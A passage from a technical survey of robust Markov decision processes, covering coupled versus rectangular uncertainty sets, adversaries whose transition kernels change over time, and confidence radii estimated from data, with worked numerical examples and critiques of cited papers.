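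This form alone does not make the problem easier, since Goyal and Grand-Clement show that any uncertainty set fits it if there are enough factors and the factors may depend on one another. They therefore assume that each factor varies independently within its own set 𝒲ⁱ, and call such uncertainty sets r-rectangular. In the simplest case, with two states, one action and one factor, both states have the same unknown distribution w, so the uncertainty set consists of the pairs (w, w). Its s-rectangular extension contains all pairs (w₁, w₂), so the two states can have different distributions.

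Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the original set and its extension have the same worst case for every stationary policy when rewards do not depend on the next state. Goyal and Grand-Clement's model meets this condition, even though its extension is much larger than the original set. Their paper nonetheless presents the model as "significantly less conservative than prior approaches".

To see why, look at one step of the recursion with some current values v. The reward for the step is fixed, so nature only has to lower the expected value of the next state:

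$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\ \min_{w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i}\sum_{s'}w^i(s')\,v(s')$$

The minimum for each factor depends on v but not on s or a. A choice of wⁱ that is worst for one state is therefore worst for every state that uses the factor, and the weights only determine how much that choice affects each state. A single choice of factors can then attain the separate minimum at every state and action. The worst kernel in the sa-rectangular extension therefore already belongs to the factor set, and nature gains no advantage from choosing transitions independently for each state and action.

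In the bridge example, a factor model can describe a wind that is bad for both bridges, but not one that is bad for one bridge and good for the other. If the agent earns its reward for being at the goal, the reward does not depend on the next state, so a factor model would have to give the same floor as the rectangular extension. But the floor is 0.45 with the opposing wind and 0.25 with its rectangular extension, so no r-rectangular set can represent that wind. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* also warns that sets driven by hidden common factors are in general not r-rectangular.

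The claim that the factor model is less conservative therefore needs a narrower reading. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that their robust policy outperformed one computed from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal kernel. This advantage must have come from differences in what the two sets allowed at individual states, not from the links between states, because every stationary policy has the same worst case under the factor set and its extension. A factor model may still justify tighter ranges at individual states, because it has fewer unknown numbers to estimate from the same records, but an analyst could put those ranges into an ordinary rectangular set and get the same worst-case guarantee.

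Grand-Clément and colleagues extend the result to several newer models, including one where both the weights and the factors are uncertain. They conclude that it "severely undermines the need for non-rectangular models". This conclusion is justified for factor models with rewards of this kind, but it does not cover the first pair of bridges, where the link between the states raises the true worst case by 0.20.

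If the reward does depend on the next state, the links in a factor model can matter, but evaluating even a single policy becomes NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this even for a model with one factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The states are a starting state and the nodes of a network, and every step draws the next node from the same unknown distribution p. The reward is 0 if the current and next nodes are connected and 1 if they are not, and a repeated node counts as unconnected. The expected reward is lowest when p is spread over the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another. With γ = ½, the worst-case return is exactly 1 divided by the size of that group, and finding this size is a standard NP-hard problem.

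### Balls around the whole kernel

An analyst may know no common cause and still doubt that every state is at its worst at once. One way to express this is to limit the total deviation from the nominal kernel:

$$\mathcal{U}_p=\{P:\ \|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta\}$$

The measure of deviation is the sum of the absolute changes in all the transition probabilities for p = 1, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes for p = 2. Limiting the total deviation means that how much the transition probabilities can change in one state depends on how much they change in the others.

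Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* how to turn this problem into simpler ones. Once nature has divided the budget β among the state-action pairs, the remaining problem is sa-rectangular and has a known solution. Each division gives a rectangular set, and the ball is the union of these sets over all possible divisions.

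The worst kernel also has a simple form, P̂ − bkᵀ. The vector b sets how much of the budget goes to each state-action pair, and k is the direction of change they all share. The policy's return falls most when the budget goes to pairs the policy visits often and the change shifts probability from good next states to bad ones.

Kumar and colleagues find the worst-case return by searching for λ*, the largest amount by which changes in the environment can reduce the nominal return. A test function F(λ) is greater than λ if the guess λ is too low, so each test halves the remaining interval. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ* lies between 0 and 10, and 20 tests locate it to within 0.00001.

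Each test requires its own maximisation, and how hard that is depends on p. The NeurIPS version of *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) claims the first polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for p = 1.

For p = 2, the earlier version uses an approximate method based on eigenvectors. In that version's experiments, a general-purpose local search found slightly larger penalties on average in the same computing time, though it sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. Every penalty the local search finds belongs to an actual kernel in the ball, so wherever it found a larger one, the approximate method had underestimated the worst-case penalty and reported too high a floor.

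The analysis also assumes that β is small enough for every table in the ball to be a valid kernel. This assumption fails whenever the nominal kernel gives a transition zero probability, since even a tiny change could make that probability negative. Most transitions in a map of roads and bridges are impossible, so an analyst would have to restrict the ball to the probabilities that can vary.

Kumar and colleagues compare volumes to support the claim that balls are less conservative. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25 percent of the cube around it, and this share shrinks exponentially with dimension. But volume is a poor measure of how much the worst-case guarantee improves. In the one-factor model, the set of pairs (w, w) has zero volume in its rectangular extension, yet both sets have the same worst case when rewards do not depend on the next state.

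Kumar and colleagues also argue that the corners of the cube, where all the probabilities are far off at once, are very unlikely. That is reasonable if the errors have separate causes, such as sampling noise in separate records, but a common cause makes the corners likely.

The bridge example shows both problems. Suppose a ball with p = 2 is centred on a success probability of 0.7 for each bridge, and only these two numbers vary. If the radius allows either bridge on its own to fall to 0.5, both together can fall only to about 0.56, and the floor is 0.31. A wind that lowers both to 0.5 lies outside the ball and takes the result below the floor. The winds that are bad for one bridge and good for the other also lie outside the ball, because they move both numbers by 0.2. A ball large enough to contain these winds also contains the corner where both bridges are at 0.5, so the floor drops to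 0.25, the same as for the rectangular set. The ball limits the total deviation without specifying which deviations occur together.

A union of small balls, one around the kernel for each wind, could represent that information. Kumar and colleagues note that their method extends to finite unions, since the analyst can evaluate the policy on each ball and keep the lowest result. They add that approximating an arbitrary set with such a union may take too many balls to be practical.

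### Gradient methods for general sets

For coupled sets with no special shape, researchers have used gradient methods, which improve a solution in many small steps. If the search for the worst kernel stops too early, the stated lower bound on performance can be false. Stopping the search for the best policy too early only yields a suboptimal policy, whose exact worst-case value is still a valid lower bound.

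Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, give two methods for finding the worst kernel in a convex set. The first uses gradient descent on the return, adding random noise at each step to escape local minima. In expectation, it gets as close as desired to the global minimum, but the guarantee requires a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

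The second method is fast but approximate. At each step it replaces the return with a linear function of the kernel, finds the worst kernel for that function and moves part of the way towards it. If it stops at tolerance ε, its error is at most

$$\delta_d\,(2\varepsilon+\delta_{\mathcal{P}})$$

Here δ_𝒫 measures how far the set is from rectangular. It is the largest extra harm nature could do in the linear problem if it could choose from the whole s-rectangular extension, and it is zero for an s-rectangular set. The multiplier δ_d, which is at least 1, reflects how much the time spent in each state can differ between kernels. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other under all kernels in the extension.

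Since the method can miss the worst kernel, a cautious analyst would subtract this error bound from the reported return. In the bridge example, leaving the reachability condition aside, the linear problem at the north-wind kernel has a minimum of 0.90 over the two winds and 0.70 over the rectangular extension. The difference of 0.20 equals the gap between the true worst case of 0.45 and the rectangular floor of 0.25. After the subtraction, the analyst can state at most 0.25, which the ordinary recursion would have given directly.

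Finding the best policy is a separate problem. Several papers had claimed that gradient descent on the policy finds a nearly optimal robust policy for any closed and bounded set of kernels, provided that each step uses an exact worst kernel. The claim relied on a property called subgradient dominance, which ensures that descent can stall only at globally optimal policies. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that this property can fail with as few as two kernels. Kitamura had made the earlier claim in a paper with other coauthors.

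Their counterexample has three states, two actions and γ = 0.9, and the agent minimises cost. The construction below reproduces its costs and shows how the descent gets stuck. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.45 each, and in a third state, which costs 1 to leave, with probability 0.1. The action "swap" always moves the agent between states 1 and 2. The effect of the action "stay" depends on the kernel. Under the first kernel, "stay" is safe in state 1, but in state 2 it sends the agent to the third state and then to state 1. The second kernel reverses the roles of states 1 and 2.

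A policy that always swaps never enters the costly state after the start, so its expected cost is 0.1. A policy that always stays has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under either kernel. If the policy that always stays is changed to swap in state 1 with a probability of 1 percent, its cost falls to 0.501 under the second kernel. Under the first kernel, staying in state 1 was safe and the agent now risks leaving it at every step, so the cost rises to 0.577. A small change in state 2 has the same effect with the kernels reversed. Every small change therefore raises the worst-case cost, and the descent stays near 0.505 even though always swapping has a cost of 0.1.

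No other method is likely to solve the problem efficiently in general. Kitamura and colleagues show that, for finite sets of kernels, even finding a policy whose cost is within a certain error of the optimum is NP-hard. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, total costs range from 0 to 10, and the result applies to any permitted error below about 3.6. The difficulty lies entirely in choosing a policy, since a given policy can easily be evaluated by computing its cost under each kernel in turn.

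Kumar and colleagues cite one of the refuted guarantees for their policy improvement method, so their claim that it reaches the best policy is no longer proven. Their evaluation method does not depend on that guarantee. Li and colleagues also use a gradient-dominance argument to claim that their method finds a globally optimal policy. The counterexample does not directly contradict their theorem, because the theorem concerns convex sets and the counterexample's set of two kernels is not convex. But convexity is not among the conditions under which Kitamura and colleagues could restore gradient dominance, so the claim needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it.

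The descent succeeds if the starting distribution gives every state some probability and either of two conditions holds. The first is that each policy has a unique worst kernel. The second is that one of a policy's worst kernels makes every action at every state at least as bad as the others do. Either condition prevents two worst cases from moving the policy in opposite directions. The second holds for sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets, where the recursion already works if rewards do not depend on the next state. It is an open question whether the descent always succeeds for s-rectangular sets.

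An analyst can make the worst kernel unique by adding to the return a penalty for deviating from the nominal kernel P₀, such as τ/2 times the squared distance. With a large enough τ, this works for any convex set of kernels, including coupled ones. The computed value is then the minimum of return plus penalty, so the return under a kernel P is only guaranteed to be at least that value minus P's penalty. This guarantee weakens as P moves further from P₀.

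Later work has begun to account for the correction. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) base their convergence proof on separate conditions for the policy and the adversary, and acknowledge that one of these conditions may require rectangularity.

When the possible common causes form a short list, a simpler procedure avoids most of these difficulties. The planner collects candidate policies from any source, including the rectangular recursion, computes each one's return under every cause on the list, and keeps the policy with the highest minimum return. For the first pair of bridges, the minimum is 0.45 for crossing and 0.40 for the detour, so the agent crosses. A better policy may exist outside the candidates, and by the hardness result no efficient method can be expected to find it in every case. The minimum computed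 for the chosen policy is still its exact worst-case return, as long as the real cause is on the list and does not change during the run.

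## Environments that change or react during deployment

Such a guarantee can fail if the cause changes during the run, even if every form it takes is on the planner's list. Suppose each wind is bad for one of the two bridges. If the wind turns between the crossings, it can be bad at both, and the guaranteed 0.45 falls back to 0.25.

The distinction between static uncertainty, where one kernel holds for the whole run, and dynamic uncertainty, where the kernel can change between steps, goes back to 2005. In passages quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), Iyengar says he wanted to guard against errors in estimating probabilities that never change but that the decision-maker knows only to within a set. That purpose calls for the static model, although a recursion that takes a new minimum at every step looks more like the dynamic one. Suilen and colleagues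 note that Nilim and El Ghaoui independently introduced the same two models, as time-stationary and time-varying uncertainty.

### What nature knows when it chooses

An environment can change on a timetable or in response to what the agent does. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases. In all three, nature chooses the kernel for each step from the same set 𝒫 and can base the choice on the whole run so far. The cases differ in what information about the current step nature can also use.

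| When nature picks the kernel | On the roads | Set that matters |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the state and the action | Somebody watches the van leave, then closes a road | sa-rectangular extension of 𝒫 |
| After seeing the state, before the action | Somebody knows the van is at the depot, but not which way it will go | s-rectangular extension of 𝒫 |
| Before seeing the state | A road crew sets the closures before hearing where the van is | 𝒫 itself |

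The extensions appear because only one row of the kernel affects the van at a time. Nature can take the eastern row from one member of 𝒫 while the van is at the east depot, then take the western row from another member when the van reaches the west depot. A link such as shared snowfall restricts each kernel but not the sequence of rows that the van encounters. Modelling the link therefore doesn't help the analyst if the environment can react to the van's position.

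If 𝒫 is already s-rectangular, hiding the state from nature makes no difference, because nature can fix a choice for each state in advance, and a product set contains every combination of those choices.

### When reacting does no extra harm

Let 𝒫 be s-rectangular, closed and bounded, and let π be a stationary policy. Write κ for nature's rule, which may use the whole history and the current state but not the current action. Grand-Clément proves that

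$$\inf_{\kappa} R(\pi,\kappa)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)$$

A reacting adversary therefore does exactly as much harm as the worst fixed kernel. The same is true for an sa-rectangular set when the adversary also sees the action.

To see why, let v be the solution of the robust Bellman equation for π, without the maximum. Whatever nature picks from the set at state s, the expected reward on that step plus γ times the expected v of the next state is at least v(s). This inequality holds at every step, however nature made its choice. Chaining the inequalities along the run shows that the return is at least v at the starting state. The fixed kernel that combines the separate minima gives exactly this return, so nature cannot lower the return further by changing the kernel during the run.

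A dispatcher who always sends the van north keeps the floor of 1.89, and one who flips a coin keeps 2.37, even if someone reads the full log every morning and resets p to any number between 0.4 and 0.9. But the uncertainty set has to match what that person can observe. If they also see which road the van takes that day before they set p, the sa-rectangular extension applies, and the coin-flipper's floor falls to 1.18.

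The theorem also requires a stationary policy. Iyengar pointed out that an adversary facing a stationary agent loses nothing by keeping the kernel fixed, but an agent facing a fixed kernel can lose by using a stationary policy. A controller that has memory or keeps learning after deployment is history-dependent, so its worst case over fixed kernels is not a guarantee if the kernel can change. An agent that sees only part of the state often needs memory. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) therefore builds its model from variables that track how nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones.

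If the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and convex, some stationary policy is optimal both against fixed transition kernels and against a nature that reacts to the state. An operator choosing a policy therefore doesn't need to know whether the real environment is fixed or reacts to the state.

### A coupled set and a two-step cycle

If the uncertainty set is coupled, a changing environment can invalidate a stationary policy's worst-case guarantee even without reacting to the agent. Grand-Clément's example has two states, 0 and 1, and a single action. The agent starts in state 0 and earns 1 on each step where the state stays the same. From either state, it moves to state 0 with probability λ and to state 1 with probability 1−λ, where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. The set is coupled because the same λ governs both states.

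Suppose first that λ never changes. On the first step the agent stays put with probability λ. From then on it is in state 0 with probability λ and in state 1 otherwise, so it stays put with probability λ² + (1−λ)². Its return is

$$R(\lambda)=\lambda+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bigl[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\bigr]$$

With γ = 0.9, the fraction is 9. The best kernel for the agent has λ = 1 and gives a return of 10. The worst has λ = 17/36 (about 0.47), where the derivative 1 + 9(4λ − 2) is zero, and gives a return of 4.99.

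If λ can change between steps, nature can set it to 0 on the first step, 1 on the second, 0 on the third, and so on. The agent then moves on every step and earns nothing. Nature can fix this schedule in advance, without observing the agent. Any machine whose conditions alternate between day and night could face something similar.

The s-rectangular extension of this set contains a fixed kernel that always moves the agent to the other state, so the rectangular floor is also 0. This floor is exact if λ can alternate, but far too low if λ stays constant. The pessimism of rectangular sets therefore protects against a common cause that changes during the run, and an analyst who replaces the rectangular floor with the higher coupled one gives up that protection.

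Finding the exact worst case is harder when the uncertainty set is coupled and nature chooses before seeing the state. Nature then faces a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the current state is not fully known. It has to plan with a probability distribution over states, which it can compute from the previous state, the previous action and its own last choice. Grand-Clément shows that a recursion over all such distributions gives the worst-case return of a stationary policy. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) matches both kinds of rectangular robust MDP with standard two-player games, but finds no such game for coupled sets.

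Stationary policies may also stop being optimal. In a four-state example with γ = ½, the best stationary policy guarantees a return of 0.30, while a policy that randomises with different odds on the first step guarantees 0.3125. Nature does not know at the start which of two states the agent is in, but it can work this out on the next step, so the agent does better by changing its odds.

### What learning costs when the environment can switch

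A dispatcher who knows that p is either 0 or 1 can learn from the first trip which road is clear. This guarantees 4.29, compared with 2.37 from flipping a coin on every trip. The first trip succeeds half the time and contributes γ/2, or 0.45. The later trips all succeed and together contribute γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ³/(1−γ²), or 3.84.

A single switch after the first trip removes the 3.84 and leaves only the 0.45. Learning does 1.92 better than the coin if the roads stay as they are and 1.92 worse if they switch at the worst moment.

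A policy could rely less on its assumptions by continuing to learn. Suppose the dispatcher always takes the road that was clear on the previous trip. A van then gets stuck only if the roads have switched since the previous trip, so each switch blocks only one trip. Early switches do the most damage because earlier trips are worth more: the second trip is worth 0.73, the third 0.59, the fourth 0.48 and the fifth 0.39.

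| Most switches nature can make | Learn once | Relearn on every trip | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.56 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.97 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 2.37 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.37 |

Relearning has a better worst-case success rate than the coin flip if the roads switch at most three times, but no policy does if they can switch without limit. On each trip, nature can then block whichever road the dispatcher is more likely to choose, so the guaranteed success rate on any trip is at most one half. Knowing what happened on earlier trips doesn't help, which is why a stationary policy is optimal even though the set of two kernels is not convex.

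### Which pairings the recursion covers

The same effect determines when the robust Bellman equation gives the best possible floor. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 combinations of what the agent's rule may use, what nature's rule may use, and the shape of the uncertainty set. In the table, "yes" means the equation's solution equals the highest floor the agent can guarantee.

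| Agent's rule uses | Nature's rule uses | sa-rectangular | s-rectangular, convex | s-rectangular, not convex | s-rectangular, agent may not randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | History | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| History | State and time | yes | yes | yes | no |
| History | State only | yes | yes | no | no |
| State and time | History | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State and time | State and time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
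| State and time | State only | yes | yes | no | no |
| State only | Any of these | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If nature chooses transitions using only the current state, it is equivalent to a fixed transition kernel. In all five exceptions, the agent uses more information than nature does. Wang and colleagues also prove that the recursion's solution never exceeds the true worst-case value, whatever information the agent and nature use. The recursion therefore still gives a valid guarantee in the five exceptions, though the agent could do better than that guarantee.

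A clock can be enough to learn from. In one of their examples, the agent starts in state I and wants to reach B, which pays 0.6 on every step forever, and to avoid C, which pays nothing forever. With γ = 0.8, being in B is worth 3. There are two possible kernels:

- Under kernel X, action 1 leaves the agent in I, and action 2 takes it to B half the time and otherwise leaves it in I.
- Under kernel Y, action 1 leads to B or C with equal probability, and action 2 takes the agent to C half the time and otherwise leaves it in I.

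The recursion gives a guaranteed return of 1, which the agent can achieve with a stationary policy that chooses action 1 with probability ¾ on every step. If the environment follows either X or Y throughout, an agent that tracks the time step can guarantee 1.2 by taking action 1 once and action 2 from then on, a slightly simpler plan than the one Wang and colleagues use. Under Y, the agent always leaves I on the first step, and the return is 0.8 × ½ × 3 = 1.2. Under X, the agent is still in I after the first step, so action 2 is now the right choice and the return is 1.6. But if the environment can switch from X to Y after the first step, an agent following this plan never reaches B and earns 0, whereas the stationary policy still guarantees 1.

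The last column matters wherever randomised decisions are unacceptable. Wang and colleagues mention medical treatment, where choosing a therapy at random is often illegal and unethical. An agent that may not randomise can sometimes base its choice on its memory of an earlier chance event instead. In their example, with γ set to 0.9, this raises the worst-case return from −3.84 to 0 if nature's choices can depend only on the state and the time. If nature's choices can also depend on the same event, nature can predict the agent's choice, and the gain disappears.

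For a fixed kernel in a nonconvex set, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores first and then commits. It tries every action in every state for 1/√(1−γ) steps, estimates the kernel, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. The theorem assumes that, under every kernel in the set, the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. As γ approaches 1, the policy's loss relative to the best floor becomes negligible as a share of the total return. But for the dispatcher's three states and two actions, their formula gives each state-action pair one sample only if exploration lasts at least 1,536 steps, which requires a γ of about 0.9999996. And if the kernel changes after exploration ends, the policy keeps following the wrong plan because it never explores again.

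Which row of the table applies depends on what the real environment can do. Wang and colleagues suggest a fixed kernel if the environment is an MDP with the same states as the simulator, and a kernel that varies with time if, say, customer demand shifts from day to day. They recommend a history-dependent adversary when the model leaves out something relevant. For example, a road crew that closes the two roads on alternate days follows a fixed rule, but p appears to jump between 0 and 1 to a dispatcher who doesn't record the day. The same advice applies to strategic competitors, such as rival bidders in online advertising auctions who adapt to the agent's past bids.

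Wang and colleagues add that many papers assume a fixed kernel but take their Bellman equation from Iyengar's theorem, which assumes a changing kernel. This is harmless for sa-rectangular sets, since their column in the table has no exceptions.

### Coupled sets over an unlimited run

All of these results assume some form of rectangularity. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* instead assumes that the kernel never changes and that only the long-run average reward per step matters. Under those assumptions, an agent that learns well enough is already optimal.

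Let α_P be the highest average reward that any policy can earn under kernel P. An agent's regret after T steps is the amount by which its total reward falls short of T times α_P. If the expected regret grows more slowly than T under every kernel in the set, the average shortfall per step shrinks to nothing, so in the long run the agent earns α_P whichever P is real. No policy can earn more than α_P under P. The agent therefore attains the best possible floor,

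$$\alpha^*=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\alpha_P$$

The proof does not rely on any assumption about the shape of the uncertainty set. It also shows that an operator can run an optimal policy without finding the worst kernel, but still has to search the set to determine the worst-case return.

When p is 0 or 1, the learning dispatcher earns 0.5 per step in the long run and the coin earns 0.25. If p can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, α* is only 0.25, because knowing p doesn't help when p is 0.5. Learning still raises the return under the other kernels, but it doesn't raise the guarantee.

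Such an agent does not always exist. Suppose there are two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to no reward, and the two kernels in the set differ in which door leads to the reward. The agent chooses once and can't return. Whatever the probability that it chooses each door, its regret is at least 0.5 per step under one of the kernels. The paper excludes such traps with a condition called weak communication, which requires that under every kernel the agent can travel between all the states that it does not eventually leave for good.

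A long-run average also ignores any finite stretch of losses. Typical learning algorithms have regret bounds that grow like √T, and the paper shows that a policy with an optimal long-run average can do arbitrarily badly over a finite period. It proposes a policy that starts by assuming the worst kernel and following the best stationary policy for it, while a statistical test compares the observed transitions with that assumption. If the test rejects the assumption, the agent switches to learning for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer, and the test requires stronger evidence to reject, so false alarms become rare. The expected total reward over T steps then never falls more than a constant below Tα*.

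Both results depend on nature using one kernel throughout. The paper's basic construction turns existing algorithms into a suitable learner by restarting them from scratch in stages of doubling length. After a single switch, the next stage would therefore learn the new kernel and the average would recover. If the kernel switches again in every stage, the theorem no longer applies.

### Environments that change slowly

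Most physical systems change over time, but few can change completely from one step to the next. A robot's joint wears gradually, and traffic builds up over an hour. Limiting how fast the adversary can change the transition kernel gives a floor on return between the floors for a fixed kernel and for an unrestricted adversary, provided the slow adversary can start with any allowed kernel. It can then keep that kernel fixed, and an unrestricted adversary can do anything a slow one can.

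For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, the two extremes coincide, so a speed limit cannot raise the floor. In a coupled set it can. Return to the two-state example and let λ change by at most L per step, with nature choosing it before seeing the state. After the first step, the probability of staying put is

$$\tfrac12+2\left(\lambda_{t-1}-\tfrac12\right)\left(\lambda_t-\tfrac12\right)\ \ge\ \frac{1-L^2}{2}$$

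With L = 0.1 this is at least 0.495, so the agent's return is at least 4.45, compared with 4.99 for a fixed λ. The bound drops to 3.37 with L = 0.5 and to 0 with L = 1, the same value as under free alternation.

*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) presents a planning method for environments that change over time. At each decision, the agent knows the current model and that its rate of change is bounded, but not how it will evolve. The agent searches a tree of possible futures, as a chess program does, and treats the environment as its opponent.

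Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, brought the idea to neural networks. They describe the environment by a vector of parameters ψ, such as the mass and length of a pendulum, and require

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$$

The worst case from a given state now depends on the current ψ, because nature can only reach nearby values. Zouitine and colleagues therefore enlarge the state to the pair (s, ψ) and let nature choose a change b of length at most L:

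$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi(s,\psi)}\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s',\psi+b)\bigr]$$

where the next state s′ follows the kernel with parameters ψ + b. They prove that repeated steps of this recursion converge to a unique solution.

The resulting policy takes ψ as an input, so the proof is useful only if the agent can observe ψ. A robot can rarely measure its own friction, for example. If ψ is hidden, Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no optimal policy based on the state alone, and that the values may not converge. Their three algorithms differ in what information they give the policy. Oracle-TC gives it the true ψ. Stacked-TC gives it the previous state and action, from which it may be able to infer something about ψ. Vanilla TC gives it only the current state.

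They added each version to two existing methods that train an agent against an adversary, M2TD3 and RARL, and tested the results on five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. Three parameters of each robot could vary, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With L = 0.001, a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. In one test, a newly trained adversary moved the parameters within this limit. In the other, the parameters stayed fixed during each run, and the score is the worst over a grid of 1,000 settings. Zouitine and colleagues scaled the scores so that TD3, a standard method with no robust training, gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. These are averages over the five robots and ten training runs:

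| Training method | Policy's input | Slow adversary | Worst fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | State | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with Oracle-TC | State and ψ | 3.07 | 0.39 |
| M2TD3 with Stacked-TC | State, previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 |
| M2TD3 with vanilla TC | State | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| RARL | State | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| RARL with vanilla TC | State | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| Domain randomisation | State | 1.47 | 0.52 |

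A score of 2.90 means 2.9 times M2TD3's improvement over TD3, not 2.9 times its reward. M2TD3 still improved greatly when trained against a slow adversary rather than one that could jump, which supports the view that unrestricted adversaries make agents too cautious for environments that drift. The convergence proof does not cover the policy that was given only the state, but that policy did almost as well as the one given ψ.

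Domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn parameters with no adversary, scored higher than the RARL-based vanilla TC agents on four of the five robots in Zouitine and colleagues' own results. They nevertheless write that the time-constrained agents beat domain randomisation on every robot.

A fixed setting is the limiting case of slow change, so a policy with a guaranteed minimum return under slow change from any starting point would keep that guarantee in every fixed setting. Yet in the last column, the agent that observed ψ scored well below M2TD3 on the worst fixed settings. The gap may be chance, since the spread between training runs is about as large, or the adversary, limited to changes of 0.001 per step, may have seldom reached the worst settings during training. Either way, these test scores don't guarantee a minimum return.

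For policies that do not see ψ, Zouitine and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the transition probabilities out of any state and action change by at most L_P in total per step, and the rewards by at most L_r, the robust value of a policy changes over t steps by at most

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r\right)t$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, the bound allows the return to change by up to 9.9 per step, even if the rewards stay constant. The return always lies between 0 and 100, so after eleven steps the bound exceeds the largest possible change.

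Other work applies the same restriction to different disturbances. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent to an approximate equilibrium of a game against adversaries whose disturbances are linked from one step to the next. In *TCRL* (2026), the limit adjusts to the size of the previous disturbance, so an attacker who disturbs the agent's sensors can increase the disturbance over time but cannot abruptly change its direction.

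## Estimating the uncertainty set from data

The guarantees discussed so far take the uncertainty set as given. In practice, an analyst usually builds it from records, so the guarantee depends on how well those records represent the environment where the policy will run. Statistical methods can bound the error from having too few records, but not the error from changes in the environment after the recording stops.

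### From counts to a radius

For each state-action pair, the analyst first estimates the nominal kernel as the share of recorded transitions that led to each next state. The uncertainty set for that pair then contains every distribution whose distance from the estimate is at most a chosen radius. Ou and Bi call such sets discrepancy-based.

The most common distance is L1, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Half of it is the total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/p̄) for a distribution p and an estimate p̄, depends on the ratios between the probabilities they assign to the same state. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability moves, so moving it to a robot position a centimetre away counts for less than moving it to one a metre away. It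 requires a measure of distance between states.

For L1 sets, *Beyond Confidence Regions* gives a standard radius:

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of recorded transitions from the pair, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one pair's set does not contain the true distribution. With 10 states, 10 actions, 1,000 recorded transitions per pair and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.17.

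The formula for the radius ψ follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of next states. For any one group, the probability that the recorded share falls short of the true probability by ψ/2 or more is at most exp(−nψ²/2). Adding up this bound over all 2^|S| groups and |S||A| state-action pairs, and setting the total equal to δ, gives the radius.

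A radius of 0.17 lets nature move 8.5 percent of the probability at every pair to the worst state. Suppose a machine earns 1 on every step while it runs, one of the ten states is a permanent breakdown, and none of the records contains a breakdown. With γ = 0.9 the estimated return is 10, but the guaranteed return is only 5.66, even though the analyst has 100,000 records in total.

Much of this caution comes from the factor 2^|S|. With 100 states and the same number of samples per pair, the radius grows to 0.40. Petrik and Russel show that |S| can replace 2^|S| if the analyst already knows how the states rank in value. In the ten-state example, this lowers the radius to 0.14.

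### Covering every pair at once

An analyst might give each state-action pair its own 95 percent confidence set. If the errors are independent, the probability that 100 such sets all contain their true distributions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A set that misses its true distribution doesn't always invalidate the guarantee, since the policy may never use that pair or the error may be harmless. But the analyst can't tell from the same data which misses are harmless.

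The factor |S||A| in the formula corrects for this. It limits each pair's failure probability to 0.0005, so the probability that at least one of the 100 pairs fails is at most 0.05, even if the errors are correlated. Because the factor is inside a logarithm, the correction only increases the radius from 0.14 to 0.17.

When the analyst knows that several transitions have the same unknown probability, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) pools their counts, which gives a smaller confidence region from the same data. This region links the probabilities at different states, so the method encloses it in a rectangular set. The resulting floor is still valid at the same confidence level, provided the probabilities really are equal.

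### What the records must be like

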